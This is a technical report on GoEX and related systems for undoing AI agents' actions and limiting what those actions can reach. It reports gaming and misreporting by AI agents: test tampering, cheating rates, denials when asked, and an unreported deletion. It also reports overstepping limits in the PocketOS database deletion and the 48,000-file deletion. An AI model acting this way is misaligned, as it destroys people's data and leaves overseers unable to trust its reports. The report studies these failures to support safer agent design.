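# GoEX: undo and damage confinement for the actions of AI agents

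## What GoEX proposes and why it checks results instead of plans

GoEX (Gorilla Execution Engine) is an open-source program that carries out actions for a language model, and the 2024 proposal behind it has the same name. A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools for actions such as running code, editing files or sending messages. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names the tool and fills in the details. Many tools reach outside services such as Gmail or Slack through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. A runtime, such as GoEX, is the software that receives the agent's proposed actions and carries them out. A side effect is any change that an action makes outside the model, intended or not.

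*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the running example of a personal assistant with access to its user's email account. The user asks it to send an important email to their boss, but it sends a sensitive email to the wrong person instead. This can happen without any software malfunctioning. The model writes a tool call with a recipient and a body, the runtime passes it to the mail service along with the user's credentials, and the mail service delivers what it received. Mail services developed for people who check the recipient and the text before clicking "Send". When an agent takes that person's place, the mail service delivers the model's mistake without that check.

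Nearly all the authors worked at UC Berkeley, where the same group had built Gorilla, a language model that writes API calls. GoEX is a position paper that argues for one way of supervising agents, describes a prototype that follows it, and lists open research questions. It reports no measurements of how often the undo works. The code seems to have had little further development, since PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists only one release, 0.0.1. That release covers five online services (Gmail, Slack, Spotify, GitHub and Dropbox), two kinds of database, and files in a folder the user chooses. The ideas therefore deserve more attention than the software, and evidence for or against them has to come from elsewhere.

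### Checking before and checking after

In pre-facto validation, a person reads the code, command or draft that an agent proposes and approves it before the runtime carries it out. In post-facto validation, the runtime acts first and the person checks the result. Patil and colleagues argue that checking afterwards is much easier in many cases, because code is notoriously hard to understand. They add that much of an agent's work is hidden from the user, such as the database queries, web browsing and notification filtering that an assistant may do before it composes an email. Lecture slides on the Gorilla project, hosted by the University of Washington, illustrate the same point with an online shopping cart, where the calls add an item, check out, dispatch the order and detect fraud. The slides identify delayed verification as the problem, since the parcel may be on its way by the time the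 order turns out to be fraudulent.

The Berkeley group considers some simpler remedies. Withholding all credentials makes an agent safe but removes most of its usefulness. Running it in a container, a sealed-off environment on the computer, works until the user wants it to change something outside, such as the state of the operating system. Even perfect isolation cannot ensure that the agent did what its user meant. The group thinks better model training is promising but unlikely to be enough alone.

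GoEX proposes letting the agent act, with two safeguards to make this tolerable. The user can undo an action, and if it can't be undone, restrictions on what the agent can access limit the harm. The user decides how much harm to accept. For example, they might tolerate a pizza going to the wrong address but not want an agent to have access to their bank account.

For this to work, four things have to be true. Patil and colleagues do not number them, but their case comes to this:

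1. People can judge a result more easily than the code or plan that leads to it.
2. Most of an agent's actions have an undo.
3. For the remaining actions, limits set in advance keep the worst outcome tolerable.
4. Someone notices a bad result while there is still time to do something about it.

The premises depend on one another. Even a flawless undo doesn't help a user who mistakes a bad result for a good one, or who checks a week late. This report later tests the claims about limits and about noticing in time. There is already a fair amount of evidence from 2026 on judging results and on the availability of undo.

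Patil and colleagues admit that their preference for checking results is "somewhat philosophical". They write that it is probably better to judge a cake by tasting it than by checking the recipe, but that with an audit report it might be preferable to check the process. The finished product reveals more of what matters in a cake than in an audit report, which can read exactly like an honest one even if its author skipped half the checks. Patil and colleagues also accept that letting an agent act without review could be unacceptable in many applications.

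The paper's own email example fits the proposal rather badly. The draft and the sent message are the same text, so by reading it after sending, the user learns nothing they couldn't have learned earlier from a glance at the recipient line. Post-facto validation helps when the result is easier to understand than the plan, as a chart is easier to read than the script that drew it. With an email, it only removes the chance to stop the message. The paper also describes a halfway option that suits such cases better. Some infrastructure products, including Amazon's cloud service, offer a "dry run", which tests a call without making any real change. Patil and colleagues suggest that other services could extend this into a preview of the result, which the user would approve before it becomes final.

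### Judging a result

Much of the case for checking results is that people are poor at checking plans. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most of the requests may well deserve approval, so the figure does not prove that users are careless, but a busy person who approves nearly every request has little reason to keep reading them.

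An example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log shows why a plan can be hard to judge. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel lines of work on a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. To catch this in advance, an approver would have to work out which names the pattern matches. Afterwards, anyone who looks at the list can see that branches are missing, but they have already been deleted.

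In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model rather than a person checks an agent's actions in advance. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive rationale cannot influence its decision. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, it let through 17%, or about nine. The sample is small, and Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Still, auto mode weakens the case for post-facto validation a little, because a tired person clicking "approve" is no longer the only alternative to checking results.

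The more serious problem for the premise is that a result can look right when it isn't. In reward hacking, an agent satisfies the checks on a task while violating its intent, for instance by tampering with the test that its code has to pass. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found such behaviour in all of its capability evaluations. It warns that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has really exploited the task or its environment. When the institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Asking the agent what it did is therefore an unreliable way to check a result, though it is the easiest. Human inspection and model judges take more effort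 and can also be unreliable at detecting reward hacking (Efroni 2026, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*).

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The best current figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI safety company launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

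These rates measure cheating, not successful deception, so they don't show how many of the bad results a user would have accepted. One test case, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), suggests how a user could accept one. An agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several teams reuse. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A user who checked the result would find the free space they asked for, but the deletion harmed people who never saw the request and don't know there is anything to undo.

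When several agents work together, they may copy a bad result even after it has been rejected, whereas post-facto validation assumes that catching a mistake ends its effects. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The agents had a shared record of everyone's submissions, and exposure to cheats then spread the cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down.

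Checking results instead of plans works when everything the user cares about is visible in the product. It is much less reliable when the harm lies outside what the user asked for, or when the agent can influence the evidence the user looks at. A record of everything the agent touched would help. Patil and colleagues suggest a step towards this, which is to attach a session identifier to an agent's calls so that services could trace its actions and possibly roll them back.

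### How much of an agent's work is reversible

GoEX does not estimate what share of actions can be undone. The closest estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents built on the company's Claude models. The researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which outside developers use to access Claude, and had Claude classify each one. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. On its face, this strongly supports the premise, and it is probably the best figure a supporter of GoEX could cite.

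This evidence is limited because Anthropic saw only its own customers' traffic, and agents built on other companies' models may behave differently. Claude assigned the labels, and privacy constraints prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. They also could not tell real actions from simulated ones. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and sampling by call gives extra weight to jobs with long runs of file edits, which are among the most reversible actions an agent takes. The results for an agent that handles customer complaints would presumably be quite different.

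Claude also judged each call in isolation, which may be the most important limitation. Copying a customer list into a folder is reversible, and so is making the folder public, but the combination is not if a stranger downloads the list before either step is undone. Even if few calls are irreversible, a large share of tasks could include one. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in a task of 100 calls would be 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. This is only an illustration, because real calls are not independent (a hundred file edits may include no irreversible step). Users are affected by the outcomes of whole tasks, but nobody has published how often those are irreversible.

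Labeling an action "reversible" also doesn't ensure that anyone can undo it. An edited file, for example, is recoverable if someone kept the old version. Complaints from users give some idea of what recovery is like in practice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that people reported in public posts, 17.2% of which involved destructive actions. A language model rated the harm as negligible in 40.7% of incidents, minor and recoverable in 38.1%, recoverable but costly in 17.1%, and irreversible or critical in 3.4%. The reports are unverified, and people who post about incidents are not a random sample, but even these complaints are mostly about recoverable things. Dividing actions simply into reversible and irreversible hides the costly recoveries, which were five times as common as irreversible or critical harm.

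The 0.8% also reflects how much people currently let agents do. Of the sampled calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Anthropic thinks both estimates may be too high, because Claude tended to identify human involvement where there was none. This supervision is loosening as users gain experience. In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Part of the rise may be people changing a default they dislike. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they monitor the work instead of approving each step.

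A third kind of supervision is interrupting the agent while it is acting, which requires someone to be watching. That is realistic for most work because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. But by early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in late September.

Many users now work in something like the way the Berkeley proposal describes, whether or not they have a working undo. Anthropic's auto mode is more selective. It lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a check, on the reasoning that the user can review those edits later through version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file. Shell commands, requests to outside services and changes elsewhere on the computer mostly need the second model's approval first. In effect, Anthropic uses post-facto validation where a dependable undo already exists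 and pre-facto validation for most other actions.

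## Undo: how GoEX reverses an action

Undoing an action can mean several things. Reversal runs a second action meant to cancel the first, such as deleting a file the agent created. Versioning returns to a saved earlier state, or discards changes before they are committed, meaning made final or visible to others. Compensation makes up for an effect without restoring the earlier state, as a refund does for a mistaken charge. GoEX offers reversal and versioning, although some of what it treats as reversal is compensation. Patil and colleagues give deleting a sent Slack message as an example of undo, but people may have already read it.

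The idea of compensation comes from database research. A transaction is a group of database operations that either all take effect or all fail. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) address transactions that last for hours or days and delay other transactions that need the same data. They propose splitting a long transaction into steps that commit separately, and giving each step a compensating transaction. If the process fails after step 3, the system runs the compensations for steps 3, 2 and 1, in that order.

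A compensation can't always put the old values back. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations, the process adds one, and another customer then books a seat, making 42. Cancelling the process's booking should subtract one, leaving 41. Writing back the old figure of 40 would lose the other customer's booking.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply this thinking to agents and sort actions into four classes:

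| Class | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action changes nothing outside the model | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | A second action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Sending a correction after an email, cancelling a ticket for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | A settled payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

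The first label is unfortunate because "idempotent" usually means in computing that repeating an action has no further effect. Setting a price to 0 is idempotent in that sense, but it still erases the old price.

Zhai and colleagues prove that if a compensable action conflicts with what the user turns out to want, no algorithm can avoid the loss involved in compensating for it. If an irreversible action conflicts, no algorithm can fully satisfy the user. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions, but they are useful in practice. A more capable model can't reduce these losses once the agent has acted, but better tools can, for instance if a service adds a cancel function or a workflow leaves its irreversible steps until last.

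The class of an action also depends on the circumstances. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever performs the undo already has the authority to write that state back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state.

### Web services, databases and files

GoEX handles three kinds of action, each in its own way. For a call to a web service such as Slack, the undo has three steps:

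1. GoEX looks for the inverse call in the Reversion Set, a table that pairs API calls with the calls that undo them.
2. If the table has no entry, the model writes an inverse call.
3. GoEX records in the table whether the inverse worked, so that later undos can use the result.

Developers decide how closely a call has to match an entry. Sometimes the call's name is enough, but Patil and colleagues warn that "delete Slack message" is not a sufficient inverse of "send Slack message". The delete call may take the number of messages as an argument, and the wrong number would remove other people's messages or leave the agent's in place. Some inverses also need preparation. For example, the runtime could save a local copy of an email before deleting it.

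For databases, the user chooses between reversal and versioning. With reversal, the model receives the original command and the database's schema, which describes the tables and columns but not their contents, and writes a command meant to undo the original. The agent's change takes effect immediately, so committing requires nothing further. With versioning, GoEX leaves the transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back, and the database itself guarantees the rollback. Patil and colleagues note that reversal scales better, because other users don't have to wait for an open transaction to finish, but it relies on the model to write a correct undo command.

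For files, too, the model can write a reverse operation, or GoEX can use Git, a version control system. GoEX restricts the agent to a chosen folder inside a Git repository (a folder whose history Git records). For folders above 200 MB, it switches by default to Git LFS, an extension for large files.

A model-written undo may be wrong, so for databases and files GoEX can test it first in a container. Copying a real database would take a lot of resources, so the model generates a minimal one from the schema, the action and the proposed undo. GoEX runs the action and then the undo on this test database, checks whether the database has returned to its starting state, and shows the result to the user, who makes the final decision. For files, GoEX copies the real folder into the container, runs both operations on the copy and compares either the file names or the full contents.

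The file test is better than the database test because it uses the user's actual data. In the database test, the model writes the undo and also invents the toy database on which GoEX tests it, so both may contain the same misunderstanding.

### An example: prices set to zero

Suppose a shop's database lists three products at 8, 10 and 15 dollars, and an agent wrongly sets all three prices to 0. A colleague then changes the second price to 12 for reasons of their own. When the user notices the agent's mistake and undoes it, the prices should be 8, 12 and 15, without the agent's change but with the colleague's. The result depends on the method:

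| Method of undo | Prices afterwards | Colleague's change |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse command written from the command and schema | A guess, such as 5, 5, 5 | Lost |
| Old prices saved, then all written back | 8, 10, 15 | Lost |
| Old prices saved, then written back only where the price is still 0 | 8, 12, 15 | Kept |
| Open transaction rolled back | 8, 12, 15 | Kept, but delayed |

The first method fails because neither the command nor the schema contains the old prices of 8, 10 and 15. The command contains only the number 0, and the schema shows only that a product has a price, so even a perfect model couldn't write the correct inverse. The method works for the flight booking because "subtract one" can be worked out from "add one" alone.

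The toy test might not catch this. If the model fills its toy database with three products at 5 dollars and writes "set every price to 5" as the undo, the test passes. On the real database, the same command would give all three products the wrong price and overwrite the colleague's 12. A toy database with three different prices would expose the mistake, so the test's value depends on the data the model chooses.

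Reversal can work if someone saves the old prices before the agent acts. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on SQLite, a small, widely used database. Their undo wrote back a saved value only if nobody had changed that row since. It restored the right value in both of their test cases, and in both cases where someone had later edited a different row. Where someone had edited the same row, it kept the newer value. These tests are tiny, but they show that an undo can preserve later edits if it checks for them.

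Restoring a complete saved copy has no such check. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on text files, it erased the later edit in all eight cases that had one. A three-way merge, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits were on the same line, it changed nothing and left the decision to a person. Judging an undo only by whether it brings back the starting state would therefore give restoring the full copy a perfect score, even though it erased every later edit.

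The open transaction also gives the right prices. A typical database locks the rows that the agent has changed, so the colleague's update has to wait. When the user rolls back, the prices return to 8, 10 and 15, the colleague's update goes through, and the second price becomes 12. Shoppers never see a price of 0. With reversal, they could place orders at 0 before the undo, and restoring the prices wouldn't cancel those orders.

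The drawback is that if the user takes an hour to check the agent's work, the colleague may have to wait an hour. Garcia-Molina and Salem wanted to solve this problem. They argue that replacing locks with another mechanism doesn't remove it, because the database must still delay the conflicting transactions or abort some of them. Holding a transaction open therefore suits a database with one user much better than the database of a busy shop.

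This also lets the user check the result after the action runs but before it becomes final, which is closer to a preview than to an undo. I think that makes it the strongest of GoEX's options, but it only works if the runtime controls the commit. When Waghmare and Sufi tested a standard database tool for agents, it committed each update before returning, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo.

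### "Wrong at most once"

Patil and colleagues admit that asking a model to write inverse calls for web services gives no guarantees. They describe their philosophy as "we allow the LLM to be wrong at most once". If an inverse fails, the Reversion Set records the failure so that the model can take it into account on its next attempt.

The one permitted error can do harm, because GoEX can't copy Slack into a container. The first trial of an inverse call therefore takes place on a live account, after an action that the user already wants to undo. If the model's inverse deletes the wrong messages, the record in the table helps only later users. The rule also permits one error for each new API call, so an agent that uses 50 unfamiliar calls could make 50 errors without breaking it.

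An inverse with a recorded success can still fail the next time. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented undo for a Git commit, which saves a version of the project. It worked for an ordinary commit. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the undo lost Git's record of the merge in progress. When another contributor had committed after the agent, the undo removed that contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. A table that matched only on the name of the call would have listed this undo as reliable after the first test.

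The runtime also has to know whether the action took place. Sometimes a service carries out a request but the confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) simulated this for tasks such as renewing subscriptions and transferring money. Two small open models completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. On the runs they could otherwise complete, they recovered from a lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Simply retrying produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of trials. These models are weak by current standards, but *UndoBench* found the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault with stronger commercial models.

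One recovery method in *UndoBench* logged the agent's actions but had no inverse actions and no way to query the service about what had happened. It recovered in 43.9% of cases, against 42.8% for plain retrying. Adding a unique label to each request helped far more on the three tasks where the service used the label to recognise repeats. On those tasks, the agents always recovered and never caused a duplicate. This supports the Berkeley group's suggestion that services should track agents' sessions, since a runtime can do little without support from the service.

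*POLAR* (2026) describes two later systems that prepare the undo more systematically. SagaLLM has a model write the compensating actions while planning the workflow, then runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS, built for repairing cloud systems, has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of executed actions so it can reverse the latest one first. Preparing an inverse early makes the system more likely to save the information needed to undo the action, but a model can still write the wrong inverse.

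For applications that need a guarantee, Patil and colleagues suggest that developers fill in the Reversion Set themselves and restrict the agent to calls they have approved as reversible. This removes the model's guesswork, and for high-stakes uses it seems clearly better than learning from failures. It is unclear, though, how much an agent restricted in this way could still do.

A registry by Waghmare and Sufi covers 536 tools that developers can connect to agents, of which 203 change something. In the draft labels, only 31 of those 203 are exactly restorable and 115 are irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance and agreed with just one of the 31 "restorable" labels, moving 15 to compensable and the rest to more serious classes. Sufi co-wrote the registry, so this was not an independent check, and part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might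 see a change. Still, if people who study reversibility disagree this much, a developer's guarantee that an action can be undone may not be very reliable without testing.

These figures are compatible with Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls are irreversible, because the registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it, while Anthropic's sample is full of routine calls. An agent limited to approved calls could probably take most of its usual steps, but it would get stuck on many tasks that end with a message, a payment or a publication.

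### Files and running programs

Undo has improved most for files. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied public reports of agents misusing files and built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem. It is named after "YOLO mode", in which an agent acts without asking for approval. YoloFS stages the agent's changes, keeping them separate from the real files until the user commits them. The agent sees its edits as if they were real, but it can't commit them itself.

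YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. GoEX lacks this check, which may let the agent catch a mistake before the user has to.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program presented as a code formatter also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, running on the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 model, let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3 it accepted the changes as normal, but they were only staged, so the user could still reject them. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original folder. The agent saw the deletion but took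 it for normal deployment behaviour, and a user in a hurry might well make the same mistake.

The projects in these tests had at most 41 lines of code, which makes unexpected changes easy to spot. On 112 routine file tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it needed the user's permission an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. A strong undo doesn't seem to make agents less useful, at least for file work.

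Zhong and colleagues criticize Git, which GoEX relies on, as a way to undo an agent's work. Git tracks only selected files inside a repository, so it misses everything outside and any files the user has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete or overwrite. GoEX keeps the agent from changing files outside the repository, but ignored files remain unprotected, and the agent may still be able to reach the history. Tracking every file with Git would be slow, because Git has to scan folders for changes and store separate copies.

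The simplest alternative is to copy the whole workspace before each risky command. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, timed this on a 250 MB project. Installing a software package took 4.69 seconds without the copy and 6.51 seconds with it, about 39% longer. (Yan puts the overhead at 14.5%, which doesn't fit these timings.) The delay is tolerable for an occasional command but adds up over hundreds. Yan's prototype also restores the copy only when a command reports an error. If a command deletes the wrong files without reporting an error, the prototype discards the copy, so it offers little help to someone who checks the result later.

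Restoring files may not be enough either. Dong, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that running programs hold information in memory. Suppose an agent changes a configuration file and starts a web server, and the user then restores the old file. The server keeps using the new settings, which no longer match the file. One remedy is to restore the files, restart the agent's environment and repeat every earlier action. In the *DeltaBox* tests this took 14.2 seconds on average, of which copying the files took only 4%.

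DeltaBox saves files and memory together, copying only what has changed since the last checkpoint. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds, a delay the system hides by saving while the model generates its next step. Restoring takes about 2 milliseconds. Two existing sandboxes that also save both files and memory needed roughly a second to save and half a second to restore. Speed no longer looks like a serious obstacle for an agent working inside a sandbox, though it was a reasonable worry when Patil and colleagues wrote about the high overhead of keeping several versions of a system.

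Even a fast snapshot can't undo an action on an outside service because, as Yan notes, restoring local files can't take back a web request. If an agent has rented a cloud server, the sandbox would have to send the provider a request to shut the server down. It would therefore need something like GoEX's Reversion Set to supply the inverse of each call.

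## Damage confinement: limiting what an action can reach

Some calls have no inverse. An email, for example, can't be unsent once a short grace period has passed. For these actions GoEX falls back on damage confinement, which bounds the worst outcome by limiting in advance what an action can reach. Patil and colleagues describe it as a way to quantify how much risk a user accepts. In their example of the pizza and the bank account, the user only has to decide which losses they could bear, not predict the agent's mistakes. "Quantify" overstates what the prototype does, since it either gives the agent access to a service or withholds it, without attaching a sum or probability to the risk.

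Confinement has to be in place before the agent acts, and it can't repair damage afterwards. It lets through the effects the user wants, such as ordering a pizza, whereas plain isolation in a sealed container would block those too. Someone therefore has to decide which effects to allow, often again for each task.

### How GoEX sets the limits

GoEX stores the keys to a user's accounts on the user's device, in a store called the Secret Intelligent Vault. For each task, the vault releases only the keys that the task needs. If the user wants to email a friend about lunch, the agent gets the key to the email account but not the bank account. GoEX identifies the services a task needs by searching the user's prompt for service names. Developers can replace this substring check with their own method, such as a model trained to match prompts to services.

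The substring check can easily release keys that a task doesn't need. Suppose the vault holds keys labelled "Slack" and "bank", and the user types "Post on Slack that the bank has been paid". The task needs only the Slack key, but the check releases both because the prompt contains both words. The agent can then reach the bank account, which the user most wanted to protect. The check can also fail to release a key that the task needs, but this is less dangerous. "Tell Priya I'm running late" names no service, so the vault releases nothing and the task visibly fails.

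The check does have the advantage of using only the user's prompt. If the agent later opens a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions to transfer money, those instructions can't unlock the bank key. A model that chose keys while the agent worked might unlock it in response. Patil and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for permissions in general. A model can handle unforeseen tasks, but a list written by hand in advance gives stronger guarantees. The paper leaves open how to combine the two.

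Patil and colleagues also want to hide keys from the model, because an outside company may be running it. One method is to replace each secret in the prompt with a dummy credential. For Slack, the prototype tells the model only where the key file is, and the model's code uses that file when GoEX runs it. This makes it harder for the key to leak to the model's provider, but it doesn't restrict what the agent does with the account, because the code still acts with the real key.

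GoEX runs that code in a Docker container, which should have only the files and network access that the task requires. For file tasks, GoEX also confines the agent to one folder and its subfolders. When GoEX tests an undo, it gives the container read-only access to the folder, so the test can change only its own copy. Users can also grant read-only access to online services, for example by letting an assistant read their email but not send any.

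### Why the misdirected email gets through

None of these limits solves the problem with which Patil and colleagues introduce their proposal, the sensitive email that goes to the wrong person:

| Limit | Effect on the misdirected email |
|---|---|
| Vault and substring check | Releases the email key, because the task needs it |
| Dummy credentials | Hides the key from the model, but the message still goes out |
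| Container | Protects the computer, but has to let the request through to the mail service |
| One folder | Helps only if the sensitive text came from a file outside the folder |
| Read-only email access | Stops the email, along with the one the user asked for |

The task requires permission to send email, and that permission covers every recipient. A narrower rule, such as "send only to my boss's address", would have prevented this mistake. But writing that rule for a single email takes about as much effort as checking the recipient line, which the user hoped to leave to the agent. Narrow rules are worth writing when they cover many tasks. For example, a company could use one rule to block its agents from emailing outside addresses, although an agent could still send a list of salaries to the wrong colleague.

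Confinement works well when the harm would require access that the task doesn't. An agent that orders pizza can't empty the user's bank account without the bank key, however badly it behaves. Confinement is much weaker against mistakes that an agent makes with the access it needs for the task.

### PocketOS: a token with too much access

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses. The founder described the incident about 30 hours later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. During a routine task in a test environment, it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It used an access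 token it found in an unrelated file to send Railway a single delete request. Within nine seconds, the request deleted the volume, which held the live data.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and writes that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete data. Crane also says that no safer kind existed, because "every token is effectively root", meaning it has full control. On Railway's side, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* lists four levels of access. The PocketOS token had the broadest, which covered everything in the account, while narrower levels included tokens for a single project or one environment within it. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) also describes the token as "account-scoped".

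Railway is the more reliable source on which permission levels existed, since it runs the system, and Crane on what the token was for. Crane's complaint is still partly justified. Account, workspace and project tokens allow the same actions in different places, so a project token could presumably still have deleted that project's data. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

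The credential's scope failed to limit the damage. A token restricted to the test environment should not have worked on live data. The agent also ignored standing instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the services have to enforce the limits. GoEX's vault would have withheld the token if it had been stored there, but the vault can't protect a key that a developer has left in a file the agent can open.

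Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, and Crane at first had to restore a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database with all its data, according to Abdelwahab, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, but Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the recovery used them.

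Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its dashboard 48 hours to change their mind, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to the API and to the backups. It therefore responded to a failure of confinement mainly by improving undo, which also protects against tokens with excessive permissions that developers have already left on their machines. At PocketOS the delay would have been long enough, because Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes.

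### The deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. The developer has removed the original post, and nobody has independently confirmed the loss. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), the most detailed account, follows the developer's analysis.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a developer's agent that was supposed to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of its eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the set of copies used for testing. An existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old one. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere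 else on the disk. These led to the live project, and the script followed them and deleted files there too. It logged 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were in the mirror.

The agent evidently had write access to the live project as well as to the mirror. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files a command can reach, but Antipov notes that the sandbox requires WSL2, a system for running Linux inside Windows, when used on Windows. There may have been no enforced limit, only an instruction to leave the originals alone and a folder that looked self-contained.

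GoEX's one-folder rule would have helped only if it checked where files are actually stored. Suppose the script deletes "mirror/data/prices.csv", and "data" is a junction that points to a folder in the live project. A simple check would allow the deletion because the path begins with the mirror's folder, even though the file is in the live project. A container that held only the mirror should have done better, because the junctions would have pointed to places that don't exist inside it.

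There is no sign that the developer recovered these files. The script also deleted most of the project's Git data. The index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but it no longer had the files' contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues pointed out this weakness in Git.

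At PocketOS, too, the action that destroyed the data could reach the ordinary backups. The most valuable use of confinement is probably to protect the means of undoing damage. A rule that no agent may touch the backups is short, applies to every task and barely reduces the agent's usefulness. If such a rule had protected recent backups, both incidents would have done their victims far less harm.

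### Holding effects back until someone checks them

A protected backup cannot recall a misdirected email. The best response is to hold outgoing actions, as well as file changes, until a person or program has checked them. The dry run that Patil and colleagues suggest would do this for email, but each mail service would have to build one.

A runtime can also hold effects back itself. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, present a runtime that treats a whole task as one transaction:

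1. As the agent works, Cordon applies its file changes to a separate view of the workspace, much as YoloFS does.
2. It puts messages and other outgoing actions in an outbox instead of sending them.
3. It records which earlier results went into each file change and each outgoing action.
4. Before anything becomes final, it checks the task as a whole. It then commits the changes and releases the outbox, discards both, or asks a person to decide.

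Chen and colleagues write the condition for a commit as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

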